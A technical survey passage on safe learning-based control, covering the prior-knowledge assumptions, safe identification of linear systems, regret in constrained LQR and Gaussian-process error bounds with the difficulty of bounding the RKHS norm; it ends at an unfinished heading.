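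*A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) proves that such a threshold exists in any number of dimensions, again with a known actuator for each. The threshold falls towards 1 as dimensions are added, and is below 1.141 for 100 dimensions and below 1.02 for 1,000. So in discrete time, even full actuation is not enough without a limit on how steep f can be. These theorems guarantee only that the state remains bounded, which is much weaker than keeping it within limits chosen in advance.

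The barrier function φ must be smooth, with a gradient that exists and is not zero wherever the algorithm needs it. A box-shaped permitted region has corners, where there is no single gradient. This premise is the easiest to meet, because the designer can round off the corners by giving up a little permitted space.

### Forms of prior knowledge

Prior knowledge for safe exploration usually takes one or more of these forms:

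| Form | What the engineer asserts | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded parameters | Unknown quantities such as mass or actuator strength lie in stated ranges | Data sheets, direct measurement |
| Smoothness | The dynamics change no faster than a stated rate, or their complexity is below a norm bound B | Physics, experience with similar machines |
| A simulator with bounded error | The real dynamics differ from the simulated ones by at most a stated amount | Comparison with the machine |
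| Offline data | Recorded runs are accurate and cover the region where learning starts | Human operators, earlier controllers |
| A safe starting policy | A given policy is safe from stated starting states | Hand tuning, design on a rough model |

An engineer can often derive one form of prior knowledge from another, as in the worked example, where the ranges for a and b led to a safe policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues begin with a rough physics-based model and assume limits on how fast the model and its error can change. They suggest using this model to design the starting policy, because most models are accurate near the target state and less accurate farther away. Vignola and colleagues allow the prior model to come from recorded data or a simulator, as long as the engineer can bound its error.

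Offline data have to be combined with an assumption that the dynamics are smooth or follow a known form of equation, such as a linear one. Otherwise, a discontinuous function can agree with every recorded run and still behave dangerously between the recorded points.

A human supervisor can replace some of this knowledge. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and, when it reaches an unfamiliar state, asks a mentor what to do. It asks less often over time, and its average reward approaches the mentor's. The agent must still assume that what it learned in one state carries over to similar states.

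*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, even an agent with a perfectly safe mentor is almost sure to cause a catastrophe unless it receives an excessive amount of supervision. The paper avoids this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then needs to know less about the dynamics in advance, but more about the mentor.

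### Whether the guarantees are circular

A theorem that assumes a safe policy in order to produce one looks circular. Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly object to earlier methods that relied on backup policies safe from every state, because it was unclear how to find such policies. Schiffer and Janson acknowledge that their own assumption, apart from a small margin, amounts to being able to identify some safe controller, but they argue that safe learning is clearly impossible without one.

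The guarantees are still useful because their conclusions are stronger than their assumptions. Berkenkamp and colleagues' method needs only a starting policy that works in a small region around the target, and it can enlarge that region. In the worked example, the engineer knew b only to within a factor of 30, and at most two experiments from x = 0 produced a policy that was safe on the whole interval. Schiffer and Janson's starting controller may be inefficient, but their algorithm's average extra cost, compared with the best controller in a chosen class, tends to zero in long runs. For their method, the objection is fair about safety, which comes mainly from the starting knowledge, while learning improves performance.

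A more serious problem is that the premises cover states the learner has not visited. A Lipschitz constant for the whole state space limits what can happen far from any data. Safe measurements can disprove such a premise but cannot prove it. If the learner in the worked example had applied 0.25 at x = 0 and observed 0.95, that would have disproved the assumed ranges, which allowed at most 0.85. But an observation of 0.25 would not have shown that the system is still linear at x = 0.9, just as small wobbles of the pendulum cannot reveal a cable that pulls only beyond 20 degrees.

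Evidence for these premises has to come from elsewhere, such as physical theory, bench tests of separate parts, or records of similar machines that have already had the kinds of accidents the learner is trying to avoid.

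## How much of a linear system has to be identified

In a linear system, the next state is one matrix times the present state plus another matrix times the action. A few exact measurements can identify such a system completely, because its behaviour near one point determines its behaviour everywhere. This makes linear systems a good test of whether safety requires full identification. A learner can often stay safe, and even steer the system to a target, without knowing all of the dynamics. The main drawback of incomplete identification is worse performance.

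### Safe tests of an unknown matrix

Ahmadi and colleagues begin with the noiseless system x(t+1) = A x(t), where A is an unknown n × n matrix. The experimenter can start the system in any state, observe it for one step, and then restart it from another state. U₀ is the set of initially plausible matrices, and U_k contains those that remain after k tests. For a one-step test, a starting state x is safe if x and Ax both lie in the permitted region for every A in U_k. Learning is complete when U_k contains a single matrix.

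Suppose there are four state variables, each of which must stay between −1 and 1, and every entry of A lies between −4 and 4. If one variable starts at 0.25 and the others at zero, no variable can exceed 4 × 0.25 = 1 in magnitude after one step. The state after that step is 0.25 times one column of A, so four such tests, one for each variable, give all sixteen entries.

Finding the best safe start is harder, because it has to be safe for infinitely many matrices. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the permitted region has flat sides, each described by an inequality hᵀx ≤ b. A start in the region is safe if, for each side, the largest value of hᵀAx over all plausible A is at most b. When linear inequalities also define U₀, finding this maximum is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Linear-programming duality replaces the maximum over A with a minimum over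 auxiliary variables, and any allowed values of these variables prove an upper bound on hᵀAx. A computer can therefore search for a start and a proof of its safety in one linear program.

The full algorithm, which first appeared in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020), repeats these steps:

1. If only one matrix agrees with U₀ and the data, return it.
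2. Find the cheapest safe start, using whatever costs the experimenter has attached to different states.
3. If this start is a linear combination of earlier ones, shift it slightly towards a safe start that is not.
4. If there is no such safe start, report that safe learning is impossible.
5. Otherwise, run the test and record the result.

After n tests, the starts form an invertible matrix X and the results a matrix Y, so A = YX⁻¹.

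The impossibility reported in step 4 is proven. If every remaining safe start is a linear combination of earlier ones, its result can already be calculated exactly from theirs, because the system is linear. Testing it would rule out no more matrices, so the set of safe starts would never grow. Longer runs would not help either, because their first step must also be safe, which limits them to the same starts.

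So n tests are enough whenever safe learning is possible. If A lies in the interior of U₀, any method needs n tests even without a safety requirement, so safety does not increase the number of tests in this setting.

The order of the tests can matter, however. In one of the paper's examples, both state variables must stay between 1 and 3, the diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1. At first, (1, 1) is the only start known to be safe. From (2, 1), for instance, the first variable could jump to 5. The test from (1, 1) gives (1, 2), which fixes the top row of A as (1, 0) and shows that the bottom row adds up to 2. The start (2, 1) is now known to be safe, since the first variable must stay at 2 and the second must land between 2 and 3. The second lands at 3, so the bottom row is (1, 1). An experimenter who had to choose both starts in advance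 could not have identified this system safely.

In the four-variable example, the only benefit of adapting the tests is a lower cost. Ahmadi and colleagues used a cost function that favours large values of the first two variables. With all four starts chosen in advance, these values could add up to at most 1. The adaptive algorithm reached 1.64, and no method could have exceeded 2.23.

### What noise changes

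If U₀ is bounded and zero lies strictly inside the permitted region, one-step safe learning is always possible, because a small enough starting state stays small under every plausible matrix. But a very small starting state is useful only if the measurements are accurate. In the four-variable example, a measurement error of 0.01 after a starting state of size 0.25 produces an error of 0.04 in an entry of A. If the entries could be as large as 400, the starting state would have to be of size 0.0025, and the same measurement error would produce an error of 4. More prior knowledge allows larger starting states, which give more accurate estimates of A.

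An experimenter who knows the structure of A still needs a bound on its size. If the experimenter knows only that A has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, then no nonzero start can be guaranteed safe. For any nonzero start x and any unsafe state y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² has rank one and takes x to y. When the size of A is also bounded, Ahmadi and colleagues can calculate the safe starts exactly for low-rank matrices and for sparse ones.

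Their one-step method can also handle bounded measurement errors and bounded disturbances. In that case, tests narrow U_k but generally do not reduce it to a single matrix.

### Longer runs

Watching the system for longer reduces the number of restarts. A two-step run from x visits Ax and A²x, so it shows what A does to both x and Ax. For almost every matrix, n/2 such runs (rounded up) are enough to identify A. The exceptions include the identity matrix, under which the system never moves and the second step reveals nothing new. This result requires U₀ to be an ellipsoid and the set of safe starts to have positive volume. Ahmadi and colleagues do not expect an exact, efficient method for finite runs of three or more steps.

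If a run can go on indefinitely, a single run from a random starting state is enough to identify almost every A, because its first n steps serve as n tests. Every later state has to be safe. Checking this exactly is NP-hard even when A is known, so the method calculates a smaller set of starting states that it can prove safe.

The one-run result assumes that every matrix in U₀ is stable, meaning that without disturbances the state always returns to zero. An assumption close to this is unavoidable, because if a plausible matrix has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, almost every starting state eventually leaves any bounded region under that matrix. An upright pendulum meets the assumption only if a controller already stabilises it under all plausible dynamics.

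In 100 random two-variable systems, the total cost of the starts averaged 3.53 with one-step tests, 1.95 with two-step runs and 2.02 with indefinite runs. One-step tests had the highest cost because they needed two starts instead of one. Indefinite runs had a slightly higher cost than two-step runs because fewer starts stay safe indefinitely.

The indefinite version can handle bounded measurement errors, but Ahmadi and colleagues leave disturbances to future work. This version also allows a nonlinear term whose size is at most a fraction γ of the size of the state. In one example, the method certifies a whole region of starting states when γ is 0.04, but only the origin when γ is 0.06. This is because one plausible matrix shrinks the state by only 5 per cent per step in its slowest direction, so a nonlinear term that adds 5.5 per cent would make the state grow.

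### Control without identification

Full identification is sometimes impossible even though the system can run safely. Suppose

x₁(t+1) = a x₁(t) + c x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = d x₂(t),

where a lies between 0 and 0.9, c and d could be any numbers, and both variables must stay between −1 and 1. Any start with x₂ = 0 is safe for ever, because x₂ stays at zero and x₁ shrinks. If x₂ starts at any other value, some plausible c or d takes the system out of the region. The algorithm would identify a in one test and then correctly report that it cannot identify the rest safely. An operator who only needs to run the system with x₂ = 0 does not need the rest. The arrangement is fragile, though, since any disturbance to x₂ could cause an accident.

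Controlling a system can require less data than identifying it, even when nothing prevents further tests. Suppose that in the system x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), the action u = −0.3 at x = 0.5 leads to x = 0.1. This one result cannot determine both a and b. For example, a = 0.8 with b = 1 fits, and so does a = 1.4 with b = 2. But every pair that fits satisfies a − 0.6b = 0.2, so the policy u = −0.6x multiplies the state by 0.2 at every step, whichever pair is correct.

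The same reasoning works with n state variables and m action variables. Put the states from n experiments into the columns of a matrix X, the actions into U and the next states into X₊. If X is invertible, the policy u = Kx with K = UX⁻¹ repeats the recorded action at each recorded state. Every plausible pair (A, B) satisfies

(A + BK)X = AX + BU = X₊,

so A + BK = X₊X⁻¹. The experimenter thus knows exactly how the system behaves under this policy without knowing A or B. If X₊X⁻¹ is stable, so is the controlled system.

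Henk van Waarde and colleagues developed this idea in their 2020 work on *data informativity*, the question of whether data are sufficient for a given task. For identification, the data must contain n + m linearly independent combinations of state and action. For stabilisation, n can be enough if they yield a stable matrix. For a drone near hover with twelve state variables and four motors, that means 12 experiments instead of 16. Ahmadi and colleagues also cite Werner and Peherstorfer (2023), who showed that noise-free linear systems can be stabilised with less data than exact identification requires.

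Stabilisation needs only slightly fewer experiments than full identification, but it also tolerates measurement errors. If the single measurement above had noise of up to 0.1, a − 0.6b could be anything from 0 to 0.4. The policy would still stabilise the system, although the experimenter would know even less about a and b.

As in the earlier example with the wall, a stabilised system can still break a limit on its way to the target. With several state variables, one of them can push another over its limit. Suppose the controlled system is

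x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 2 x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t),

with limits of ±1 on both variables. Every run converges to zero, but a run that starts at (0, 1) moves next to (2, 0.5), far outside the limits. A run from (0, 0.5) reaches x₁ = 1 and goes no further. Because X₊X⁻¹ predicts every run under the policy, an experimenter can calculate in advance which starts are safe, but only for this policy and without noise. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that most methods for learning to stabilise a system ignore such limits. The experiments that supply the data have to be safe as well, and for that the experimenter still needs prior knowledge.

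### What safety costs in performance

A learner that knows only that a − 0.6b = 0.2 can use the policy u = −0.6x, but it cannot tell whether a gentler policy would have a lower cost, because the effect of changing the policy depends on b. Researchers study this question with the *linear quadratic regulator*, a linear system with a cost of q x² + r u² at each step, where q x² penalises distance from the target and r u² penalises effort. *Regret* is the learner's total cost over T steps minus the expected cost of a comparison controller chosen with full knowledge of the dynamics.

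Without constraints, the best achievable regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Constrained problems include ones whose limits are too loose to matter, so no method can do better than √T on all of them. In several earlier results with constraints, regret grows like T^(2/3). When T is a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the system.

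The rates differ because estimation errors affect cost differently with and without a constraint. Suppose a learner explores for N steps, which adds a cost proportional to N and leaves an error of about 1/√N in its estimates of a and b. Near the best unconstrained controller, the cost is almost flat, so an error of ε adds only about ε² per step. The total is then about N + T/N, which is smallest at N = √T. With a constraint, the learner has to keep a safety margin proportional to ε, which can add a cost proportional to ε at every step. The total becomes N + T/√N, and the best N is about T^(2/3).

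*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), by Dean, Tu, Matni and Recht, is an early paper on the constrained problem. Its method safely adds random perturbations to collect data and improves the controller only at the end. Schiffer and Janson say the method achieves T^(2/3) regret, but later papers describe its guarantee as a bound on how far the final controller falls short of the best one.

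Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, improve the controller during a single run. They assume the initial uncertainty is small enough for one known linear controller to stabilise every plausible system. The noise must be bounded, but it must also disturb the system in every direction so that the data are informative.

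Changing the policy during a run can also break a safety limit, even if the old and new policies are each safe when used from the start. For example, a system with a = 0.9, b = 1 and noise of at most 0.1 might have to keep its state within ±1 and its action within ±0.2. If the state starts at zero, the policy u = 0 is safe because the state stays within ±1, and u = −0.8x is safe because it keeps the state within about ±0.11 and the action within about ±0.09. But if the learner switches from u = 0 to u = −0.8x when the state is near 1, the action is about −0.8, four times its limit. Changing the policy in stages, to −0.2x, then −0.5x, then −0.8x, avoids this if the state has time to settle after each change. Li and colleagues likewise keep successive policies close together and leave an extra margin for the changes.

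*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves √T regret with any number of state variables. The algorithm first calculates the best policy under optimistic assumptions about the dynamics. It then moves this policy towards one already known to be safe until it meets the constraints under pessimistic assumptions.

The regret results differ in more than their rates:

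| Work | State variables | Noise | Constraint | Comparison controller | Regret, apart from logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Any number | Bounded | Limits hold for every possible disturbance | Best safe linear | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | One | Sub-Gaussian | Limits on the expected next position | Best in a class that meets continuity conditions | T^(2/3), or √T if the noise is large |
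| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | One | Sub-Gaussian | Limits on the expected next position | Best truncated linear | √T |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Any number | Gaussian | Each limit holds with probability 1 − δ at each step | Best stable linear under the same constraint | √T |

Sub-Gaussian noise is noise whose extreme values are no more likely than those of some normal distribution. It includes all bounded noise.

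### How a constraint can produce data

Schiffer and Janson's faster rate depends on the safety limit sometimes forcing the controller off its linear policy, which produces data that can separate a from b. Data from a fixed linear policy cannot do this, as with u = −0.8x in the previous section. Suppose the true values are a = b = 1, the policy is u = −0.5x, and the expected next position must not exceed 0.5. At x = 1 the action is −0.5, and the average result gives the equation a − 0.5b = 0.5. If noise then moves the system to x = 1.5, the policy's action of −0.75 would break the limit, so the controller uses −1 instead. The average result gives a second equation, 1.5a − b = 0.5, and the two equations together determine a and b. The action −0.75 would have given 1.5 times the first equation, which adds no new information about a and b.

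If the noise is large compared with the permitted range, such corrections happen in a constant fraction of steps. The estimation error after t steps then falls to about 1/√t without further deliberate exploration. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". A margin that adds 1/√t to the regret at step t adds about 2√T over T steps, so the regret grows at the same rate as in the unconstrained problem. Their 2024 theorem guarantees this √T rate only when the noise has a constant probability of carrying the system roughly from one limit to the other. Gaussian noise meets this condition if the limits don't move apart as T grows.

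Their 2025 paper removes the condition by treating small noise separately. The learner first explores for about √T steps, which leaves an error of about T^(−1/4). If the noise is small enough, the best unconstrained controller needs a safety correction in at most a fraction T^(−1/4) of steps, and each correction worsens performance by about T^(−1/4). Over a million steps, that is at most about 32,000 corrections of 0.03 each, or 1,000 in total, again apart from constants and logarithms. If the noise is larger, the constraint is active often enough to speed up learning.

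### Why the comparison controller matters

A controller can have low regret and still perform poorly if the controller it is compared with is poor. The usual comparison is with the best linear policy u = −Kx that never violates the constraint. With unbounded noise, x can be arbitrarily large, so (a − bK)x stays within fixed limits only if a − bK = 0. Only one linear policy satisfies this, and it cancels the whole state at every step, however large a control input that takes.

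With a = b = 1, noise of variance 1, a cost of x² + 10u², and limits of ±5 on the expected next position, the only safe linear policy is u = −x, which has an average cost of 11 per step. Without the limits, the best policy is about u = −0.27x, with an average cost of about 3.7. It would break the limits only a few times in a million steps, so correcting those actions hardly changes the cost. A learner with an average cost of 8 would have negative regret against the safe linear policy but more than twice the cost of the corrected policy.

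The corrected policy is an example of a *truncated linear controller*. It follows u = −Kx unless the expected next position would cross a limit, in which case it places the expected position exactly on the limit. Unlike a linear controller, which has to respond symmetrically, it can treat the two sides differently, for instance when a room may safely become much warmer than its target temperature but only slightly colder.

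Hutchinson and colleagues instead allow a small probability of violation at each step, so many linear controllers can satisfy the constraint even with Gaussian noise. But a probability of δ = 0.01 allows an average of ten violations of each limit in 1,000 steps.

Safety can still increase regret when a learner matches the √T rate, because the rate omits constants that depend on the limits, the noise and the initial uncertainty. Truncated linear controllers are also not necessarily the best safe controllers, and Schiffer and Janson leave open whether a learner can achieve even T^(2/3) regret against the best of all safe controllers.

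## Error bounds on a learned nonlinear model

A few exact measurements can identify a linear system, but a nonlinear f can behave differently in every region, so no finite set of measurements determines it. The learner needs a method that predicts f at untried points and bounds the error of each prediction. In most theorems on safe exploration, this method is *Gaussian process regression*, which estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements.

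### Prediction and uncertainty

Let z stand for a state and an action together, z = (x, u). The engineer first chooses a *kernel* k(z, z′), which expresses how closely the values of f at z and z′ are related. A common choice is the *squared exponential* kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

It is 1 when the two points coincide and close to 0 when they are several *length scales* ℓ apart. *Matérn* kernels also fall with distance but allow rougher functions, and a parameter ν sets how smooth the functions must be. The learner models each component of the next state separately. If the engineer has a rough physical model, the learner only has to model the error in that model. Below, f stands for one component of whatever the learner models.

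After n measurements, the prediction μ(z) (the *posterior mean*) and the uncertainty σ(z) (the *posterior standard deviation*) follow from

μ(z) = c(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − c(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ c(z).

The vector y holds the measurements, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and c(z) holds the kernel values between z and each measured point. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the engineer enters. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The uncertainty is √k(z, z) before any measurements and falls near measured points.

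Suppose the learner has a single measurement of 0.5, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, so λ = 0.01. At the measured point, the prediction is 0.495 and the uncertainty 0.10. One length scale away, the prediction is 0.30 and the uncertainty 0.80. Three length scales away, the prediction is almost 0 and the uncertainty almost 1, as if there were no data.

The formula for σ(z) does not contain y. For a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends on where the learner has measured but not on the results, so even surprising measurements do not increase it.

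The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for every z and after every number of measurements.

The plausible dynamics are then all functions that stay within these limits. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* also keeps the limits from all earlier updates, so new data can never enlarge the set. Safety proofs usually require only that the model be calibrated, so another model, such as an ensemble of neural networks, could replace the Gaussian process if someone could prove that its limits hold.

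β has to be larger than the familiar two standard deviations because the bound must hold for every z. Limits of two standard deviations contain a normally distributed value about 95 per cent of the time, but they contain all of 100 independent values less than 1 per cent of the time. A learner that searches for states that look safe may well find a place where the limits are wrong.

### Where β comes from

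Each kernel has its own space of functions, called a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). It contains sums of the form f(z) = Σ αᵢ k(zᵢ, z), together with their limits. The norm of such a sum is

‖f‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)).

A single squared exponential bump of height 2 has norm 2, and taller or more rapidly varying functions generally have larger norms. The theorems assume that ‖f‖ is at most a known number B. The formula for β then follows in three steps:

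1. Even with exact measurements, the prediction would be wrong between the measured points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this part of the error is at most ‖f‖ σ(z), and so at most B σ(z).
2. Noise in the measurements adds a further error of at most σ(z) S/√λ, where S measures the combined effect of all the noise so far. S is the same for every z, so a single factor β can serve the whole space.
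3. With probability at least 1 − δ, S never exceeds σ₀ √(2(γ + ln(1/δ))), where σ₀ is the noise level and γ is the information gain.

Adding the two parts gives

β = B + (σ₀/√λ) √(2(γ + ln(1/δ))).

In step 3, the learner chooses each measurement based on earlier, noisy ones, so a bound for independent data would not be enough. The proof instead uses a *self-normalised* inequality, which compares the accumulated noise with how much the learner has already measured in each direction. In an earlier version, the bound grew with the number of parameters, so it was useless for infinite-dimensional spaces. Chowdhury and Gopalan removed this dependence in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017), using what *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) calls a "double mixture" technique.

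Berkenkamp and colleagues use the version

β = B + 4σ₀ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

With B = 2, σ₀ = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, this gives β = 2 + 0.4 × √25.6, or about 4.0. Where σ(z) is 0.05, the true value would be within about 0.2 of the prediction.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) states that the theorem behind this version requires λ to be at least 1. Engineers usually set λ to the actual noise variance, here 0.01, as do the formulas in Berkenkamp and colleagues' appendix. Then σ₀/√λ equals 1, and the general formula gives a β of about 9.0. Vignola and colleagues also use a form without the noise factor. With λ = 1 the smaller β is valid, but σ(z) is larger, 0.71 instead of 0.10 at the single measured point above. An engineer who combined a β of 4.0 with the σ(z) for λ = 0.01 would get limits less than half as wide as the general formula requires.

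Adding state variables or choosing a smaller δ increases β only slightly, because the number of variables and δ both appear inside a logarithm. For a drone with twelve state variables, dividing δ among them raises β from 9.0 to about 9.4.

### Information gain

The information gain γ is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) that any n measurements can produce. With λ = 0.01, a measurement far from all others contributes 2.3. A hundred measurements at the same point contribute only 4.6 in total, because the later ones add little new information. The γ of 20 in the example therefore equals that of about nine measurements taken far apart.

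For a squared exponential kernel with d inputs, the standard upper bound on γ grows like (ln n)^(d+1). For a Matérn kernel, it grows like n^(d/(2ν+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d counts both state variables and actions, so it is 3 for the pendulum and 16 for a drone with twelve state variables and four motors. With ν = 2.5, ten times as much data multiplies the Matérn bound by about 2.4 for the pendulum and 5.8 for the drone.

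For the squared exponential kernel, the drone's bound on γ is (ln n)^17. Ignoring constants, this exceeds n until n passes 10³¹. Since γ never grows faster than n, the bound is not useful for any realistic amount of data.

Vignola and colleagues' proof that learning finishes in finite time requires γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of measurements. With the Matérn rate above, ν must therefore be greater than d. Common choices of ν, such as 1.5 and 2.5, are too small even for the pendulum.

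Fiedler and colleagues recommend replacing the maximum γ with ½ ln det(I + K/λ), evaluated on the actual measurements. This value is easy to compute and never larger than γ, which makes the theoretical β more practical.

### Checking the premises

**The kernel.** The true f must belong to the kernel's function space, which is a strong requirement for the squared exponential kernel. Functions in its space are so smooth that any function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. The loose cable from the earlier example pulls on the pendulum only beyond 20 degrees, so an engineer who uses this kernel for the model's error has ruled out the cable before the first test.

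A rougher kernel can allow for such a kink. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, list the norm of |x|, which has a similar kink, as 1.53 for the roughest of three Matérn kernels and infinite for the other two. A smooth kernel's space contains functions very close to |x|, but their norms can be very large. A function may also belong to the space for one length scale ℓ but not for another.

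The noise must average zero whatever the learner has done before, with extremes no more likely than those of a normal distribution of known spread. A sensor that sometimes drops out and reports zero violates this. Other kinds of noise have their own proven bounds. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive one that holds with certainty if the noise has a known maximum. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tests its bound in a simulated control task. When data was scarce, the controller succeeded far more often with this bound than with an older one.

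The learner must observe everything that affects the next state, apart from noise. For example, a drone's motors produce less thrust as the battery runs down, so if the state omits the battery's charge, the same z gives different results at the start and end of a flight. Averaging does not remove these differences because they are not independent noise.

The error bound requires the dynamics to stay the same, because the formula weights old and new measurements equally. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, a hundred measurements at one point with noise of 0.1 give an error bound of about 0.06 there. If a worn bearing then changes f by 0.1, the true value lies outside the bound, and σ(z) does not increase in response.

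An engineer can investigate the noise and the state with bench tests and look for drift by repeating old measurements, but the norm bound B is harder to check.

### Why data cannot verify the norm bound

Suppose a learner has made many exact measurements, and every result was zero. The function f = 0 fits them and has norm 0. A function that is zero at all the measured points but has a spike of height 1 at an untested point where σ is 0.1 fits just as well. Its norm must be at least 1/0.1 = 10. If more measurements reduce σ there to 0.01, a function with this spike must have a norm of at least 100, but it can still fit the data.

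Assuming B = 2 limits the spike to 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. These limits depend on both the assumption and the data, and the data cannot confirm the assumption. Wenzel and colleagues explain that, in general, finite data give only a lower bound on ‖f‖, which is the norm of the lowest-norm function that passes through the measurements.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, engineers cannot currently derive an upper bound on the norm from the prior knowledge they typically have either. Vignola and colleagues interpret B as the gap between a simulator and the real machine. A bound on the norm limits the size of this gap, but the norm can be large even when the gap is small. For example, sin(2πx) never exceeds 1, but its norm is 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7 in Wenzel and colleagues'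 three Matérn spaces. An engineer who finds that a simulator is never wrong by more than 0.1 therefore still does not know B.

If B is too low, the limits are too narrow and the learner may certify unsafe actions. Fiedler and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller's settings. SafeOpt models performance directly instead of the dynamics, but it relies on the same error bounds. It may try a setting only if the lower limit on its performance is acceptable. They ran it 10,000 times on one random function with norm 10:

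| Choice of β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the formula, with B = 2.5 | 1,338 |
| From the formula, with the true norm | 0 |

With δ = 0.01, the theory allows about 100 failures. A single test function shows that a wrong B can be dangerous, but not how often. In a test on 100 functions, the limits with β = 2 failed somewhere in 27 per cent of data sets on average, and the rate varied widely between functions. The test was severe because the measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which the limits had to hold.

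Fixed values of β are common in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 in their pendulum simulation because the theoretical limits were too conservative. They note that this gives a high-probability condition for each state separately, not for all states jointly. The pendulum never fell during learning, which shows that the method can work, but the experiment does not show that the theorem's guarantee applied.

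Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of SafeOpt in which the true norm was 5. SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1, and with B = 25 it was too cautious to find the best setting in the available time. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which approximates a Gaussian process to make safe control faster, still needs B for its error bound.

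### Replacing B with a limit on slope

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, assumes a Lipschitz constant L and a maximum noise E instead of B. It subtracts E from each measurement to get a lower estimate of the true value, then uses the Lipschitz rule described earlier to extend safety from the measured setting to its neighbours. The true value can never be below that estimate, so the guarantee holds with certainty. A Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but its β no longer affects safety, so the engineer can tune it freely.

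A Lipschitz bound is a weaker assumption than a norm bound. With the squared exponential kernel above, a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ. The converse is false, since |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but does not belong to the squared exponential space.

L is also easier to relate to physics. Gravity's contribution to the pendulum's acceleration changes with angle at a rate of at most g/l, about 9.8 per second squared for a one-metre rod. To allow for a possible cable, an engineer can add a term to L for the cable's greatest plausible stiffness, even without knowing where it starts to pull.

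But safe data cannot verify L, just as they cannot verify B. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. This objection is fair when L must be estimated from data alone, but less so when an engineer knows the masses, lengths and stiffnesses involved. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it does not in some contrived cases, though it explored well in their experiments.

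### Estimating B from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during learning. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. It may discard some of the largest norms, just under 80 with the paper's settings, and it uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network trained on artificial functions can raise this estimate but not lower it. The algorithm repeats the procedure as data arrive and never reduces B.

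The proof assumes that the norm of the true f comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Under this assumption and the paper's settings, the learner stays safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, and this bound holds with 99 per cent confidence. An earlier algorithm by the same group, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimated the norm, but its guarantee covered only the estimate, not the learner's safety.

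In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low twice. The test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions that the algorithm generates, so the result is weak evidence about machines that violate the assumption. A more realistic test used a Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The algorithm tuned two settings of the real machine's controller in 30 trials, all of them safe. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. If the random functions rarely have narrow spikes, the estimate will not account for one in f.

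Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate ‖f‖ by extrapolation. As the learner adds measurements on an ever finer grid, the norm of the lowest-norm function that passes through them rises towards ‖f‖. If f is smoother than the kernel requires, the gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing. They fit a curve of this form to the computed norms and take its limit as the estimate. For sin(2πx) and the roughest Matérn kernel, the estimate was 4.4986, and the true norm is 4.4988.

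That slight underestimate shows that the result is not a strict upper bound. A second version aims for an upper bound, but its estimate for this function and kernel, 4.4987, was still slightly too low. In every other case where the true norm could be calculated, the second version's estimate was at least as large as the true norm. Both versions need exact, safe measurements throughout the region, at up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. This suits functions that a computer can evaluate without risk, such as a slow controller that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation. A learner exploring unknown dynamics cannot take such measurements, because the safe region is not yet known.

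### Unknown kernel parameters

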